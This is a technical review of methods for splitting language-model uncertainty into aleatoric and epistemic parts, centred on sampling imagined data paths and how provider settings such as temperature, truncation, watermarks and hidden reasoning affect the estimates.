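*Semantic Energy* (2025) states that semantic entropy reflects only aleatoric uncertainty rather than the total, and *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) derives the same classification. The derivation treats the model's weights as the unknown, so any variation that remains when the weights are fixed is aleatoric by definition. All the answers come from one set of weights, so the variation among them is all aleatoric. If the unknown is instead a fact about the population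 that the prompt describes, the same variation contains both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) also notes that the boundary between the two depends on the setting.

*Semantic Energy* also points out that semantic entropy is zero when a model gives the same wrong answer five times. Sampling paths would not help here, because if a model with the martingale property puts all its probability on one answer, it does so at every later step too, and both parts of the uncertainty are zero.

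### Changing the prompt between samples

Several methods split the uncertainty by changing the prompt between samples. The entropy formula allows this because it holds for any unknown and, as Aldomà and colleagues note, even when the distribution over the unknown is only approximate.

Ling, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification for In-Context Learning of Large Language Models*, vary the demonstrations, meaning the solved examples in the prompt. In one task, a model labels the emotion in a sentence. They decode several answers for each of several sets of demonstrations, which gives one distribution of labels per set. They call the average entropy within a set epistemic uncertainty and attribute it to the model and its decoding settings. They call the additional entropy from pooling the sets aleatoric uncertainty and attribute it to the demonstrations. If one set always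 produced "joy" and another always produced "love", there would be one bit of aleatoric uncertainty and no epistemic uncertainty. The entropy calculation requires token probabilities, but they also provide a variance-based version for black-box models.

For a coin, this almost exactly reverses Falck and colleagues' labels. Suppose a model follows the flat-prior coin rule and receives many sets of 50 tosses of a fair coin. Its predictions have a variance of 0.0046 across sets, which Ling and colleagues' scheme would class as aleatoric. The posterior variance of θ after one set with 25 heads is 0.0047, which Falck and colleagues' scheme classes as epistemic. The figures are close because both reflect how uncertain θ remains after 50 tosses. Ling and colleagues restrict their method to tasks such as classification, where each input has a definite answer, so they do not need a category for the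 randomness of the toss itself. Their method also requires several sets of real examples, and the drug company has only one set of 50 patients.

Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, vary the question instead. They first tried to separate ambiguous questions from clear ones by giving ChatGPT different examples in the prompt, as a substitute for training different models, but the estimated aleatoric uncertainty hardly differed between the two groups. They then had a language model write clarifications of each question. For "Who is the president of this country?", each clarification would specify a different country, such as the United States. They count disagreement between the answers to different clarifications as aleatoric uncertainty, and the average uncertainty remaining within each clarification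 as epistemic.

They acknowledge that this use of "epistemic" departs from the traditional one, and it depends on the assumption that ambiguity is the only source of aleatoric uncertainty. A request to predict the next toss of a fair coin isn't ambiguous, so the method would class the full bit of uncertainty as epistemic. Ambiguity is also irreducible only in the sense that more training would not remove it, since the user could remove it by naming the country.

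A more recent version replaces the grouping of answers with a continuous measure of similarity. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models*, Walha, Gruber and colleagues (2025) generate up to ten clarifications of a question and ten answers to each. A separate model converts every answer into a vector, and a kernel function gives each pair of vectors a similarity between 0 and 1. They divide the matrix of similarities by the number of answers so that its eigenvalues add up to 1. They then calculate the entropy of the eigenvalues as if they were probabilities, which is called the von Neumann entropy. Two answers with similarity s have eigenvalues (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2, so the entropy is one bit for unrelated answers, zero for identical ones and 0.81 bits for a similarity of 0.5. The entropy of all the answers together is the total uncertainty, the average entropy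 within each clarification is the epistemic part, and the difference is the aleatoric part.

Walha and colleagues tested whether the aleatoric part identifies ambiguous questions. Their score is the probability that a randomly chosen ambiguous question ranks above a randomly chosen clear one, so guessing would score 0.5. With Microsoft's Phi-4 on a dataset of ambiguous instructions, their method scored 0.86, Hou and colleagues' method 0.72 and semantic entropy 0.61. On 200 natural questions, the scores were 0.69, 0.63 and 0.53. With Llama 4 Maverick on the same natural questions, the two clarification methods were practically tied at 0.60, and semantic entropy scored 0.46. Semantic entropy measures total uncertainty, so one would expect it to do poorly on this test. Walha and colleagues also tested total uncertainty as a predictor of wrong answers, but they did not test the epistemic part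 separately.

None of these methods has the same unknown as Falck and colleagues' split:

| Method | What differs between samples | Name for the disagreement this causes | Name for the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Semantic Uncertainty*; Lin and colleagues | Only the random draw | No split | No split |
| Ling and colleagues | Demonstrations | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
| Hou and colleagues; Walha and colleagues | Clarifications of the question | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
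| Falck and colleagues | Imagined data points | Epistemic | Aleatoric |

Two numbers labelled "epistemic" are therefore comparable only if they come from the same row. Only the last row applies to the drug trial, because the company has one set of records, a clear question and an unknown success rate.

### The path procedure

The procedure for sampling paths is short:

1. Put the n real data points in the prompt, with a description of what they are.
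2. Let the model generate m more points, one after another, so that it sees all earlier points each time.
3. Reduce the path to an estimate of θ.
4. Return to the original prompt and repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are J paths.
5. Examine the spread of the J estimates.

Falck and colleagues describe two ways to carry out step 3. One is to read the model's prediction for the point after the path ends, since that prediction approaches θ∞ as the path grows. The other is to fit a parameter to the imagined points by maximum likelihood, choosing the value of θ that makes those points most probable. For a coin, that value is the share of heads in the path. In their general method, Fong and colleagues instead calculate the quantity of interest from the real and imagined data together.

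Falck and colleagues chose to fit only the imagined points in their experiments. A measurement such as 1.3 takes up several tokens, so a model's probabilities for the next token do not directly give its prediction for the next measurement. In the coin experiments, their prompt described the data as independent tosses of a coin with an unknown probability. They used 20, 50 or 100 real tosses and 200 paths, either half or twice as long as the real data. When they measured the spread, they kept the real tosses in the same order for every path in a run. Otherwise, the predictions of a model sensitive to order would vary with the ordering, and that variation would look like epistemic uncertainty.

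Fitting requires a likelihood, which is easy to choose for a coin. Falck and colleagues simulated patients with or without a fever and treated the two groups as two separate coins. Choosing a likelihood takes more judgement when the inputs are continuous. Jayasekera and colleagues ran the path method with Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models on a simulated classification dataset, and fitted the paths with linear, quadratic, cubic and kernel-based likelihoods. They also measured the gap between the total uncertainty implied by the fitted paths and the total they observed directly. Any user can make this comparison, and a large gap means that the two parts do not add up to the uncertainty of the model's actual predictions.

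The points in a path can also be answers, instead of records or measurements. *From Drift to Coherence* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applies the procedure to the answers a model gives when it is asked one question repeatedly and sees its earlier answers each time.

### Using pairs of points

For yes-or-no data, coded as 1 and 0, the calculation with the two coins becomes a general formula. In an exchangeable model, the probability that any two imagined points are both 1 is the average of θ². Subtracting the square of the average of θ gives the variance:

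$$\operatorname{Var}(\theta\mid z_{1:n})=P(Z_{n+1}=1,\,Z_{n+k}=1\mid z_{1:n})-P(Z_{n+k}=1\mid z_{1:n})^2,\qquad k\ge 2.$$

The right-hand side is the covariance of the two points, which is positive only because they share the same unknown θ. The formula contains no limit, so in principle a path of two points is enough.

For the unfamiliar coin with no real tosses, 200 such pairs would give an estimate of 0.083 with a standard error of 0.017, which easily distinguishes it from the fair coin. Real tosses make the two coins harder to distinguish. After 25 heads in 50 tosses, the flat-prior rule gives two more heads a probability of 1/2 × 27/53, or 0.2547, compared with 0.25 for a coin known to be fair. The difference, 0.0047, is the epistemic variance, and its square root, 0.069, is the posterior standard deviation of θ.

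A small incoherence could easily hide a difference of this size. Falck and colleagues calculate that the errors in the pair probabilities must be small compared with 1/n for the formula to give a meaningful variance. They mark a band of width 0.1/n on their plots as acceptable. For 50 tosses, the band is 0.002 wide, which is about two-fifths of the quantity to be estimated.

### Paths that stop early

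Longer paths provide many pairs at once, but an estimate from a path of finite length has an error of its own. Suppose a model follows the flat-prior rule, has seen 25 heads in 50 tosses, and generates paths of 25 tosses. The right answer for the standard deviation is 0.069. The three ways of reading a path give the following:

| Estimate from each path of 25 tosses | Standard deviation across paths |
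|---|---|
| Share of heads among the imagined tosses | 0.121 |
| Share of heads among real and imagined tosses | 0.040 |
| The model's prediction for the next toss | 0.039 |

The share among the imagined tosses varies too much because 25 tosses are a small sample. Even if θ were exactly 1/2 on every path, the share would have a standard deviation of 0.1. The other two estimates vary too little because the 50 real tosses are the same on every path and 25 imagined ones can't change the result much.

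The excess in the first row is easy to calculate. Let V be the epistemic variance and T the total variance of one toss, which is p(1 − p) for a current prediction p. Given θ, the share of heads in m tosses has a variance of θ(1 − θ)/m, and the average of θ(1 − θ) is the aleatoric part, T − V. By the law of total variance, the variance of the share across paths is

$$V_m=V+\frac{T-V}{m}.$$

With the numbers above, this is 0.0047 + 0.2453/25, or 0.0145, and its square root is 0.121. Two-thirds of the variance comes from the luck of the imagined tosses. Solving the equation for V gives the correction:

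$$V=\frac{m\,V_m-T}{m-1}=\frac{25\times0.01453-0.25}{24}=0.0047.$$

This is the covariance formula again, averaged over all the pairs in a path. The aleatoric part is then T − V, or 0.245.

The same correction applies to the drug trial. Suppose each arm has 25 real and 25 imagined patients, about half the real patients in each arm have recovered so far, and the model treats the two arms' recovery rates as independent, with flat priors. The difference in recovery rate between the two groups of imagined patients will have a standard deviation of about 19 percentage points across paths. Luck alone would produce 14 points. Subtracting the variance due to luck from the total variance leaves a standard deviation of about 13 points for the real difference in recovery rates. A company that treated all 19 points as epistemic uncertainty would overestimate what it could learn from more patients.

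Falck and colleagues do not make this correction. They show that the excess variance is of order 1/m, and they compare each language model with a reference Bayesian model that uses paths of the same length, so both variances contain a similar excess. For a coin, when the path is half as long as the real data, the standard deviation is about 1.75 times too large, however many real tosses there are. The comparison of how uncertainty shrinks with more data is therefore still fair, but the measured spreads are not estimates of epistemic uncertainty.

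Statisticians who design their own prediction rules usually face the opposite error, because their estimates include the real data. *Asymptotics for parametric martingale posteriors* (2024) compares 50,000 paths that stop at a total of 30 data points with paths that continue to 20,000 points. The short paths give a distribution that is noticeably too narrow. The paper corrects this by adding normally distributed noise at the end of each short path, with the variance that the missing steps would have contributed, which brings the distribution very close to the correct one. In *Martingale posteriors for flexible regression via recursive least squares* (2026), stopping when the real data make up a tenth of the total omits about 10 percent of the variance, and without a correction the intervals are 5 to 8 percent too narrow.

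This remedy requires a formula for the missing variance. Under the flat-prior rule, after 50 real tosses, the variance of predictions at the end of a path of m tosses is m/(52 + m) of the epistemic variance, or about a third when m is 25. Nobody has such a formula for a general-purpose language model, which may respond to its own output more or less strongly than the flat-prior rule does. The correction to the share of heads needs only T and m, which is a practical reason to prefer fitting the imagined points alone. Without a correction, either estimate would need paths of about 1,000 tosses to reduce the error in the variance to 5 percent.

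No correction is needed if the population is finite and the path ends at its last member. Suppose there will be only 100 tosses, and the first 50 gave 25 heads. The share of heads among all 100 has a standard deviation of 0.049, which is lower than 0.069 because the results of half the tosses are already known.

### How many paths

Even after the correction, the estimate depends on which paths the model happened to generate. The variance of J roughly normal values has a standard error of about √(2/(J − 1)) times the variance. For 200 paths of 25 tosses this is 0.0145 × √(2/199), or 0.00146, and multiplying by 25/24 for the correction gives 0.0015. The estimated epistemic variance is 0.0047, so the standard error is about a third of the estimate. A 95 percent interval for the standard deviation of θ runs from about 0.04 to 0.09. The estimate is accurate enough to show that the model isn't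 certain of θ, but not to tell whether its posterior matches one based on 50 tosses or one based on 100. Reducing the error to a tenth of the estimate would take about 2,000 paths.

The length of the paths matters too. The following standard errors all assume a budget of 5,000 imagined tosses:

| Paths | Tosses per path | Standard error of the epistemic variance |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 2 | 0.0050 |
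| 200 | 25 | 0.0015 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.0014 |
| 50 | 100 | 0.0015 |

Pairs are inefficient here because their standard error is larger than the 0.0047 they are meant to estimate. The best path length for this rule is about the number of real tosses, although half or twice that length is nearly as good. With more real data, short paths soon become too noisy to be useful. After 100 heads in 200 tosses, the epistemic variance is 0.0012, and 200 paths of 25 tosses give an estimate whose standard error is also 0.0012.

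These calculations assume that the model is exchangeable. If it isn't, sampling more paths only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity. For example, a model's imagined tosses might be independent, so that it has no epistemic uncertainty, while its probability of heads drifts from 0.50 on the first imagined toss to 0.52 on a later one. The covariance formula then gives 0.50 × 0.52 − 0.52², or −0.010. A variance can't be negative, and this error is twice the size of the true variance for the flat-prior rule after 50 tosses. Subtracting the product of the two tosses' means, instead of the square of the later one, would remove this particular error.

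The recency-weighted rule has no drift, but the estimator still gives a misleading result for it. All of the rule's uncertainty is epistemic according to the decomposition, but the corrected estimate from paths of 25 tosses would put the epistemic share of the variance at only about 17 percent.

Paths at least make this failure detectable. In an exchangeable model, every pair of imagined tosses has the same covariance. Under the recency-weighted rule with a current prediction of 2/3, the covariance is 0.022 for the next two tosses and 0.149 for the 101st and 102nd. A user can therefore compare early pairs with late ones to find a problem that a martingale test would miss, if the paths are long enough for the difference to exceed the sampling error.

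## The access and sampling settings the method needs

A user who works only with samples still depends on how the provider runs the model. The path procedure assumes that:

1. the weights stay the same while the user collects the paths;
2. every token is a draw from the model's own distribution, which no setting has altered;
3. the user can put generated points back into the prompt;
4. generated points look exactly like real ones in the prompt, so that the model cannot tell them apart.

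Providers sometimes replace the model behind a name, as OpenAI did with "chat-latest" on 7 October 2026. If half the paths came from a version that gives heads a probability of 0.45 and half from one that gives it 0.55, the difference would add 0.05², or 0.0025, to the variance across paths. For a coin with 25 heads in 50 real tosses, the apparent epistemic variance would rise from 0.0047 to 0.0072, although neither version had become less certain. A model name that includes a date refers to a single version, so using one reduces this risk.

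### Completion and chat interfaces

The last assumption matters because there are good reasons for a model to treat generated outcomes differently from data. Suppose the prompt contains three heads in four real tosses, followed by a generated head labeled as the model's own output. The generated head is not evidence about the coin, so a model could reasonably ignore it and keep assigning heads a probability of 2/3, however many tosses it generates. This satisfies the martingale property but makes the generated tosses independent. Two heads in a row then have a probability of 4/9 instead of 10/21, and the sampled paths show no epistemic uncertainty, even though four tosses reveal little about θ.

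Falck and colleagues discuss this problem in their appendix. Their prompts consist of an instruction, the real data and then the imagined data, in one unbroken list. They could use Llama 2, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5 through a completion interface, which continues any text it is given and so can extend the list directly. OpenAI offered GPT-4 only through a chat interface, which adds markers to separate the user's text from the model's. They therefore asked GPT-4 for one data point per call and added each point to the end of the list in the user's message before the next call.

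A chat interface is much more expensive to use because it needs a separate call for each point. Generating 200 paths of 100 points takes 200 calls through a completion interface and 20,000 through a chat interface. Each chat call must also include the whole list so far. With a 30-token instruction and 50 real tosses at two tokens each, the completion calls send 26,000 tokens and the chat calls send about 4.6 million. The 100 chat calls within a path must run one after another, although different paths can run at the same time. Falck and colleagues used GPT-4 only for the coin experiments with at most 50 real tosses and for the patient records.

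Moving the points into the user's message removes the labels, but the model is still replying to a message rather than continuing a list. A difference between GPT-4 and the other models could therefore come partly from the interface.

The format of each data point in the prompt can matter too. Falck and colleagues replaced the digits 1 and 0 with words such as "tiger" and "hedgehog" and saw no important change. They decided against separating the digits of numbers with spaces, which other researchers do for time series, partly because GPT-2 often produced unrelated text in that format. Kim and colleagues put each multiple-choice answer on its own line. Otherwise the model could produce two successive answers of "A" as either two tokens or the single token "AA", which would make the probabilities of single answers ambiguous.

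### What temperature does to a coin

Most programs that sample from a language model have a temperature setting, T. It raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the distribution unchanged, lower values favour the likelier tokens, and higher values even out the probabilities. If the model gives heads a probability of p, the program samples heads with probability

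$$q=\frac{p^{1/T}}{p^{1/T}+(1-p)^{1/T}}.$$

If the model gives a toss outcome a probability of 2/3, sampling at a temperature of 0.5 raises that probability to 0.80, and sampling at a temperature of 2 lowers it to 0.59. Along a path, each toss sampled from these changed probabilities goes back into the prompt, and the model treats it as evidence when predicting the next toss.

Take a model that follows the flat-prior coin rule exactly. After n tosses, its next prediction is a weighted average of the current one and the new toss, with a weight of 1/(n + 3) on the toss. The expected change in the prediction is therefore

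$$\mathbb{E}[p_{n+1}\mid z_{1:n}]-p_n=\frac{q_n-p_n}{n+3},$$

where $q_n$ is the altered probability at step n. This is zero for every p only if T = 1. After three heads in four tosses, sampling at a temperature of 0.5 moves the expected prediction from 0.667 to 0.686. In general, a temperature below 1 pushes predictions away from 1/2 toward the nearer extreme, and a temperature above 1 pulls them toward 1/2.

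To see where the paths end up, return to the Pólya urn. Changing the temperature means that the chance of drawing white is proportional to the number of white balls raised to the power α = 1/T, and likewise for red. Probabilists call this an urn with nonlinear reinforcement. An argument due to the statistician Herman Rubin gives its limits:

1. Give each colour its own random clock, which adds a ball of that colour whenever it rings. When there are k balls of the colour, the wait for the next ring has an exponential distribution with a mean of 1/k^α. The chance that white rings first is then proportional to its count raised to the power α, so the order of the rings has the same probabilities as the order of the draws.
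2. At a temperature of 0.5, α is 2. The mean waits are 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, and their sum is finite. Each clock would therefore ring infinitely often in a finite time. With probability 1, one clock gets there first, when the other has rung only finitely often. From some point on, every draw is the same colour.
3. At a temperature of 2, α is 1/2. The time a colour needs to reach k balls grows like 2√k, while its random variation grows only like the square root of ln k. Both colours therefore reach any large number of balls at nearly the same time, relative to the total, and the share of white balls converges to 1/2.
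4. At a temperature of 1, the time to reach k balls grows like ln k, and its random variation stays bounded without dying out. A lead in time becomes a lasting ratio between the two counts, which is why the share settles at a different value on each run.

The same argument works for any temperature other than 1, even though changing the temperature leaves the model's prediction rule unchanged. Below 1, every path eventually produces only heads or only tails, so all the uncertainty looks epistemic. Above 1, every path converges to the same limit, so all of it looks aleatoric.

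These limits take a long time to appear when there are many real tosses, but the error is already large on short paths. With 25 heads in 50 real tosses and paths of 25 imagined tosses, the corrected estimator from the previous section would on average give the following:

| Temperature | Standard deviation of the share of heads | Estimated epistemic variance | Real tosses that would justify the estimate |
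|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.147 | 0.0121 | about 18 |
| 1 | 0.121 | 0.0047 | 50 |
| 2 | 0.110 | 0.0021 | about 117 |

A user would conclude that the model had learned much less or much more from the data than it had. If the record has equal heads and tails, checking whether the average imagined toss drifts over time would not reveal the error, because symmetry keeps the average at 1/2 at any temperature. The error is easier to see with an uneven record. After 35 heads in 50 tosses, the rule gives the next toss a 0.69 probability of heads, but sampling at a temperature of 0.5 raises that to 0.84.

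When a data point spans several tokens, the program applies the temperature to each token separately, so the effect on the whole point depends on how the tokenizer splits it. There is no simple formula for this effect.

### Truncation

Another common setting, top-p, removes unlikely tokens. The program ranks the tokens by probability, adds them to a list in that order until their total probability reaches a chosen level, and samples only from the list. AWS's *Request and Response*, a reference for Claude models on Amazon's cloud service, gives a default level of 0.999, which would rarely affect coin-flip samples, but lower levels can distort the results more.

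Suppose a trial has recorded a side effect in 4 of 100 patients. The flat-prior rule gives the next patient a 5/102 chance of the side effect, or 4.9 percent, with a posterior standard deviation of 2.1 percentage points. If top-p is 0.95, the program removes the side effect as a possible outcome, because "no side effect" already has a probability of 95.1 percent. The first imagined patient therefore has no side effect, which makes the side effect even less likely in the next prediction, so it never appears in any path. Every path is identical, and the user would estimate both kinds of uncertainty as zero.

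For a coin with no previous tosses, sampling with a top-p of 0.9 follows the flat-prior rule until the predicted probability of heads first reaches 0.9 or 0.1. Every toss after that has the same result. Without truncation, the predicted probability would converge to a value above 0.9 or below 0.1 in a fifth of the paths. All of these paths must cross one of the thresholds, so at least a fifth of the truncated paths end in a constant run.

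Truncation also narrows the spread of numerical data. Removing the least likely tenth of a normal distribution with variance 1 reduces the variance to 0.62. In their experiments with simulated measurements, Falck and colleagues treat a sample variance below 1 as a sign that no Bayesian model with the right likelihood could have produced the data. That inference is sound only if the sampler does not cut off the tails.

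### Watermarks

A further difficulty with Claude models is that all the current ones watermark their text, including text obtained through the API, according to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. Ordinary sampling uses a random number to choose between plausible words. According to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), a secret key and a few of the preceding words now determine that choice, and anyone who has the key can later look for the pattern.

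In ordinary prose the preceding words keep changing, so the choices still look random, but a list of coin tosses has few distinct contexts. If each choice depended only on the key and the last four tosses, and the model's prediction stayed close to 1/2, the same four tosses would always produce the same fifth. With only 16 possible runs of four, a path would start repeating within 16 tosses. All the paths would also be identical, because they start from the same prompt.

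The watermark's effect may be much milder. The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka says the key and recent tokens bias the draw toward certain candidates, which would leave some randomness. But even a fixed bias for each context would break the assumption that the paths are independent draws from the model's distribution. Anthropic reports seeing no effect on the content, creativity or readability of Claude's text, but those are properties of single replies, and the path method depends on how hundreds of replies to the same prompt vary. On six older models, including Claude Opus 4.6, the watermark may be missing when the user changes the temperature or truncation from its default, but changing those settings also alters the distribution being sampled.

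### What providers allowed in late 2026

The newest models give users less control over sampling than the ones Falck and colleagues tested. Many of them produce hidden reasoning before each answer, and OpenAI's setting for the amount of reasoning is called "reasoning effort". OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* says developers must remove the temperature, top-p and log-probability settings from a request unless reasoning effort is "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna support "none", but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not. This implies that the first three models accept the temperature, top-p and log-probability settings when reasoning is off, although the guide does not say so outright.

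Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* instructs developers to leave out temperature, top-p and top-k (a setting that keeps only the k most likely tokens) when using Claude Fable 5.2. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 already returned an error if a developer changed any of the three from its default. The guide's list of baseline settings has no option for log-probabilities.

Google documents more options for its interface. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* describes a setting that returns the log-probability of each chosen token, and another that returns the log-probabilities of up to 20 top candidates at each step. Users can also set the temperature and a seed, a number meant to make repeated requests return the same response, though Google Cloud does not guarantee that they will. A user who samples paths should vary the seed or leave it out, because otherwise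 the 200 paths might be nearly identical. The page describes the interface in general, and a particular Gemini model may not accept every option.

The path method needs a temperature of 1 and no truncation, so a provider that fixes these settings for everyone still supplies the right distribution. But without log-probabilities, a user can't check the settings by comparing the model's reported probabilities with the frequencies in its output, and has to trust the provider.

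Continuing a partial reply has also become harder. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, from 2025, describes how a developer could write the beginning of Claude's reply and have the model continue it. This would have been cheaper than Falck and colleagues' workaround. With the real data inside the reply, real and imagined points would have carried the same label, and one call could have generated a whole path. Attempting this on Claude Fable 5.2 returns an error, and Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* state that it can also return one on the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5.

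Base models, which are trained to predict text but not yet to follow instructions, suit a completion interface best. In 2023, OpenAI labelled its completion interface "legacy" and said it did not plan to release new models for it. The three remaining models were babbage-002, davinci-002 and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which does follow instructions. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page gave their shutdown date as 28 September 2026, and by November it no longer listed them among upcoming shutdowns. OpenAI says it will shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which are older chat models, on 14 January 2027.

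Falck and colleagues' work on GPT-3.5 through the completion interface is therefore difficult to repeat. So is their experiment in which they trained a small GPT-3 model on simulated tosses and patient records with OpenAI's fine-tuning service. OpenAI has already closed the service to new customers, and existing customers will be unable to start new training jobs from 6 January 2027.

### Hidden reasoning before each answer

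If a model writes hidden reasoning r before it gives a data point z, its one-step predictive distribution is an average over all the reasoning it might have written:

$$p(z\mid\text{prompt})=\sum_{r}p(r\mid\text{prompt})\,p(z\mid\text{prompt},r).$$

Each answer is still a valid draw from this distribution, even if the user never sees r. The definition of the martingale property doesn't refer to how the model arrives at its predictions, so the path method still applies in principle.

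If the model reasons before answering, the answer's log-probability depends on the reasoning sampled in that call. Suppose the reasoning settles on heads half of the time and tails the other half, and the model then gives the chosen side a probability of 0.99. The predictive distribution is 50-50, but the answer's log-probability in any single call corresponds to 99 percent. The user would have to average over many calls, which loses the main advantage of having log-probabilities.

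Reasoning can also change how the model interprets the task. In the experiment with patient records, Falck and colleagues ask the model to "output your prediction" for the next patient's diagnosis. A model that reasons carefully might work out that the disease has a probability of 2/3 and then answer "yes" every time, since that is the best single prediction. Every path would then consist only of "yes", as it would at a temperature of zero. Asking explicitly for a random draw would avoid the misunderstanding, but the model would then need a source of randomness. If the reasoning has already settled the answer, the variation between paths comes from the reasoning and not from the probability the model calculated.

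The reasoning for one point must not remain in the prompt for the next, because it would reveal which points the model had generated and could carry over a plan, such as alternating heads and tails. Starting a new conversation for each point avoids this. On Claude Fable 5.2, the interface partly enforces this separation by returning an error, by default, when a program edits an earlier message and then sends back reasoning that followed it. The path procedure edits the user's message at every step, so the program has to drop the old reasoning.

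The cost also rises. Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. For the 20,000 chat calls above, the prompts would cost about $37, and 500 tokens of reasoning per toss would add another $400.

Developers can still turn off hidden reasoning on the three GPT-6 models that accept "none" and, according to Anthropic, on Claude Sonnet 5.5 except at the highest effort levels, but they can't on Claude Opus 5.5. Users can't always inspect the reasoning either, since Claude Haiku 5.5 omits it from the response by default and provides a summary only on request.

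### Open weights and log-probabilities

A model with published weights can meet all four assumptions. The user can keep a fixed copy, sample at a temperature of 1 without truncation or a watermark, and give the model a plain list to continue. Developers often publish a base version too. Falck and colleagues used a single graphics processor for each run of Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. However, results from an open model don't show how a closed one behaves, which a company that already relies on a closed model may need to know.

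Open weights also provide exact probabilities, which can replace a lot of sampling. For a coin, three prompts are enough to calculate the covariance of the next two tosses: the real data alone, the real data followed by heads, and the real data followed by tails. After 25 heads in 50 tosses, this calculation would give 0.0047 for a model that follows the flat-prior rule, whereas an estimate from 2,500 sampled pairs has a standard error of 0.0050. The number of prompts grows quickly with the length of the sequence, but 1,023 are enough to calculate the exact probability of every ten-toss sequence. A closed model that returns log-probabilities for both outcomes would allow the same calculations.

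Kim and colleagues use this kind of access to follow how Llama 3.1 8B's probabilities change as it answers a multiple-choice question repeatedly. They calculate the probability of each answer from the model's raw output scores, so they don't have to distinguish real changes from sampling noise. They also fine-tune the model to make its predictions more coherent, which requires access to the weights.

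The methods for measuring uncertainty differ in how much access they need:

| Method | Minimum access | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Falck and colleagues: sampled paths | Samples | Generated points go back into the prompt in the same format as the real data |
| Ling and colleagues: variance version | Samples | Several sets of solved examples |
| Lin and colleagues: similarity of answers | Samples and a similarity judge | The judge can be a simple count of shared words |
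| Hou and colleagues; Walha and colleagues: clarified questions | Samples and a similarity judge | A model that writes the clarifications |
| *Semantic Uncertainty*: original version | Log-probabilities and a similarity judge | None |
| Ling and colleagues: entropy version | Log-probabilities | Several sets of solved examples |
| Jayasekera and colleagues: bounds from a few imagined examples | Log-probabilities, or enough samples to estimate entropies | Imagined examples in the prompt |
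| Kim and colleagues: exact probabilities of repeated answers | Log-probabilities | A fixed list of possible answers |
| Kim and colleagues: fine-tuning for coherence | Weights | Computing power for training |
| *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*: posterior over added weights | Weights | A fine-tuning dataset |

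## Tests of whether language models satisfy the martingale property

Training a language model to predict the next token of existing text doesn't involve checking whether its predictions form a martingale. Arguably, training should still produce this property as a by-product, at least for data whose order doesn't matter. Falck and colleagues tested this idea.

### Why training might produce coherent predictions

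The first stage of training, pretraining, minimises log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If p is the distribution of the next data point after some history and q is the model's prediction, the expected loss is

$$-\sum_z p(z)\log q(z)=H[p]+\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q).$$

The entropy H doesn't depend on the model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when q = p and positive otherwise. The best prediction is therefore the distribution of what followed that history in the training data.

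Suppose the training data are lists of coin tosses, each from a different coin, with the coins' probabilities of heads spread evenly between 0 and 1. In two-thirds of the lists that begin with three heads in four tosses, the next toss is heads. To minimise its loss, the model learns to predict 2/3, which is also what Bayes' rule gives with a flat prior, although nobody gave the model a prior. Predicting 3/4, the share of heads so far, would raise its average loss on that toss by 0.025 bits.

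*What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (Aswadi, Ma and Wei, 2026) studies transformers, the usual architecture of language models, trained on data of this kind. With unlimited data, a flexible enough network and perfect optimisation, the predictions would equal the posterior predictive distribution after every history, and so would be exchangeable. Real training only approximates this, but the approximation can be good in simple cases. Aswadi and colleagues gave a small transformer trained on coin tosses a prompt with 5 heads in 32 tosses, sampled continuations, and calculated the share of heads in each completed sequence. The distribution of these shares closely matched the exact posterior.

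Other researchers had applied the idea to language models. According to Falck and colleagues, Xie and colleagues proved in 2021 that a model perfectly trained on text from a hidden Markov model must infer the prompt's underlying concept by Bayes' rule. In a hidden Markov model, each word depends on an unseen, changing state. Ye, Namkoong and two co-authors argued in 2024 that pretraining and in-context learning amount to Bayesian inference in de Finetti's sense.

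Ordinary text breaks the assumptions because web pages and books aren't lists of independent draws from one source. Even a list of numbers may be sorted, record something that changes over time, or consist of coin tosses invented by someone who avoids long runs. Most lists also end and are followed by other text. A model that predicted all this perfectly would be Bayesian about text, and its violations of the martingale property on lists would be justified.

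Log loss also does little to correct predictions for rare prompts, because they contribute little to the average. Aswadi and colleagues trained a transformer on data from only eight linear relationships. Its paths reproduced the correct posterior when the prompt came from one of the eight, but for a new relationship they matched neither the posterior based on those eight nor the one based on the wider population the eight came from. Aswadi and colleagues could not tell whether these paths represented an unusual belief or no belief at all. Developers also train most models further to follow instructions, and that stage has goals other than predicting text.

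### Three statistics

The martingale property has infinitely many consequences, so Falck and colleagues chose a few that matter in practice and that a user can check with sampled paths.

One statistic measures drift in the mean. With J paths of m points each, it is the average of the first half of a path minus the average of the second half:

$$T_1=\frac{2}{Jm}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\sum_{i=1}^{m/2}\left(g\big(z^{(j)}_{n+i}\big)-g\big(z^{(j)}_{n+i+m/2}\big)\right).$$

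For a coin, g(z) is z, and a negative value means that heads became more frequent along the path. The tests on numerical data also used g(z) = z², which reveals changes in spread.

Another measures drift in correlation. If the martingale property holds, then once a toss is known, all later tosses have the same distribution. Heads should be followed by heads just as often one toss later as k tosses later, so the following should be close to zero:

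$$T_{2,k}=\frac{1}{Jm}\sum_{j}\sum_{i}\Big(z^{(j)}_{n+i}\,z^{(j)}_{n+i+1}-z^{(j)}_{n+i}\,z^{(j)}_{n+i+k}\Big).$$

The sums run over all paths and over positions i from 1 to m − k − 1. A model that reproduced people's habit of switching too often between heads and tails would give a negative value.

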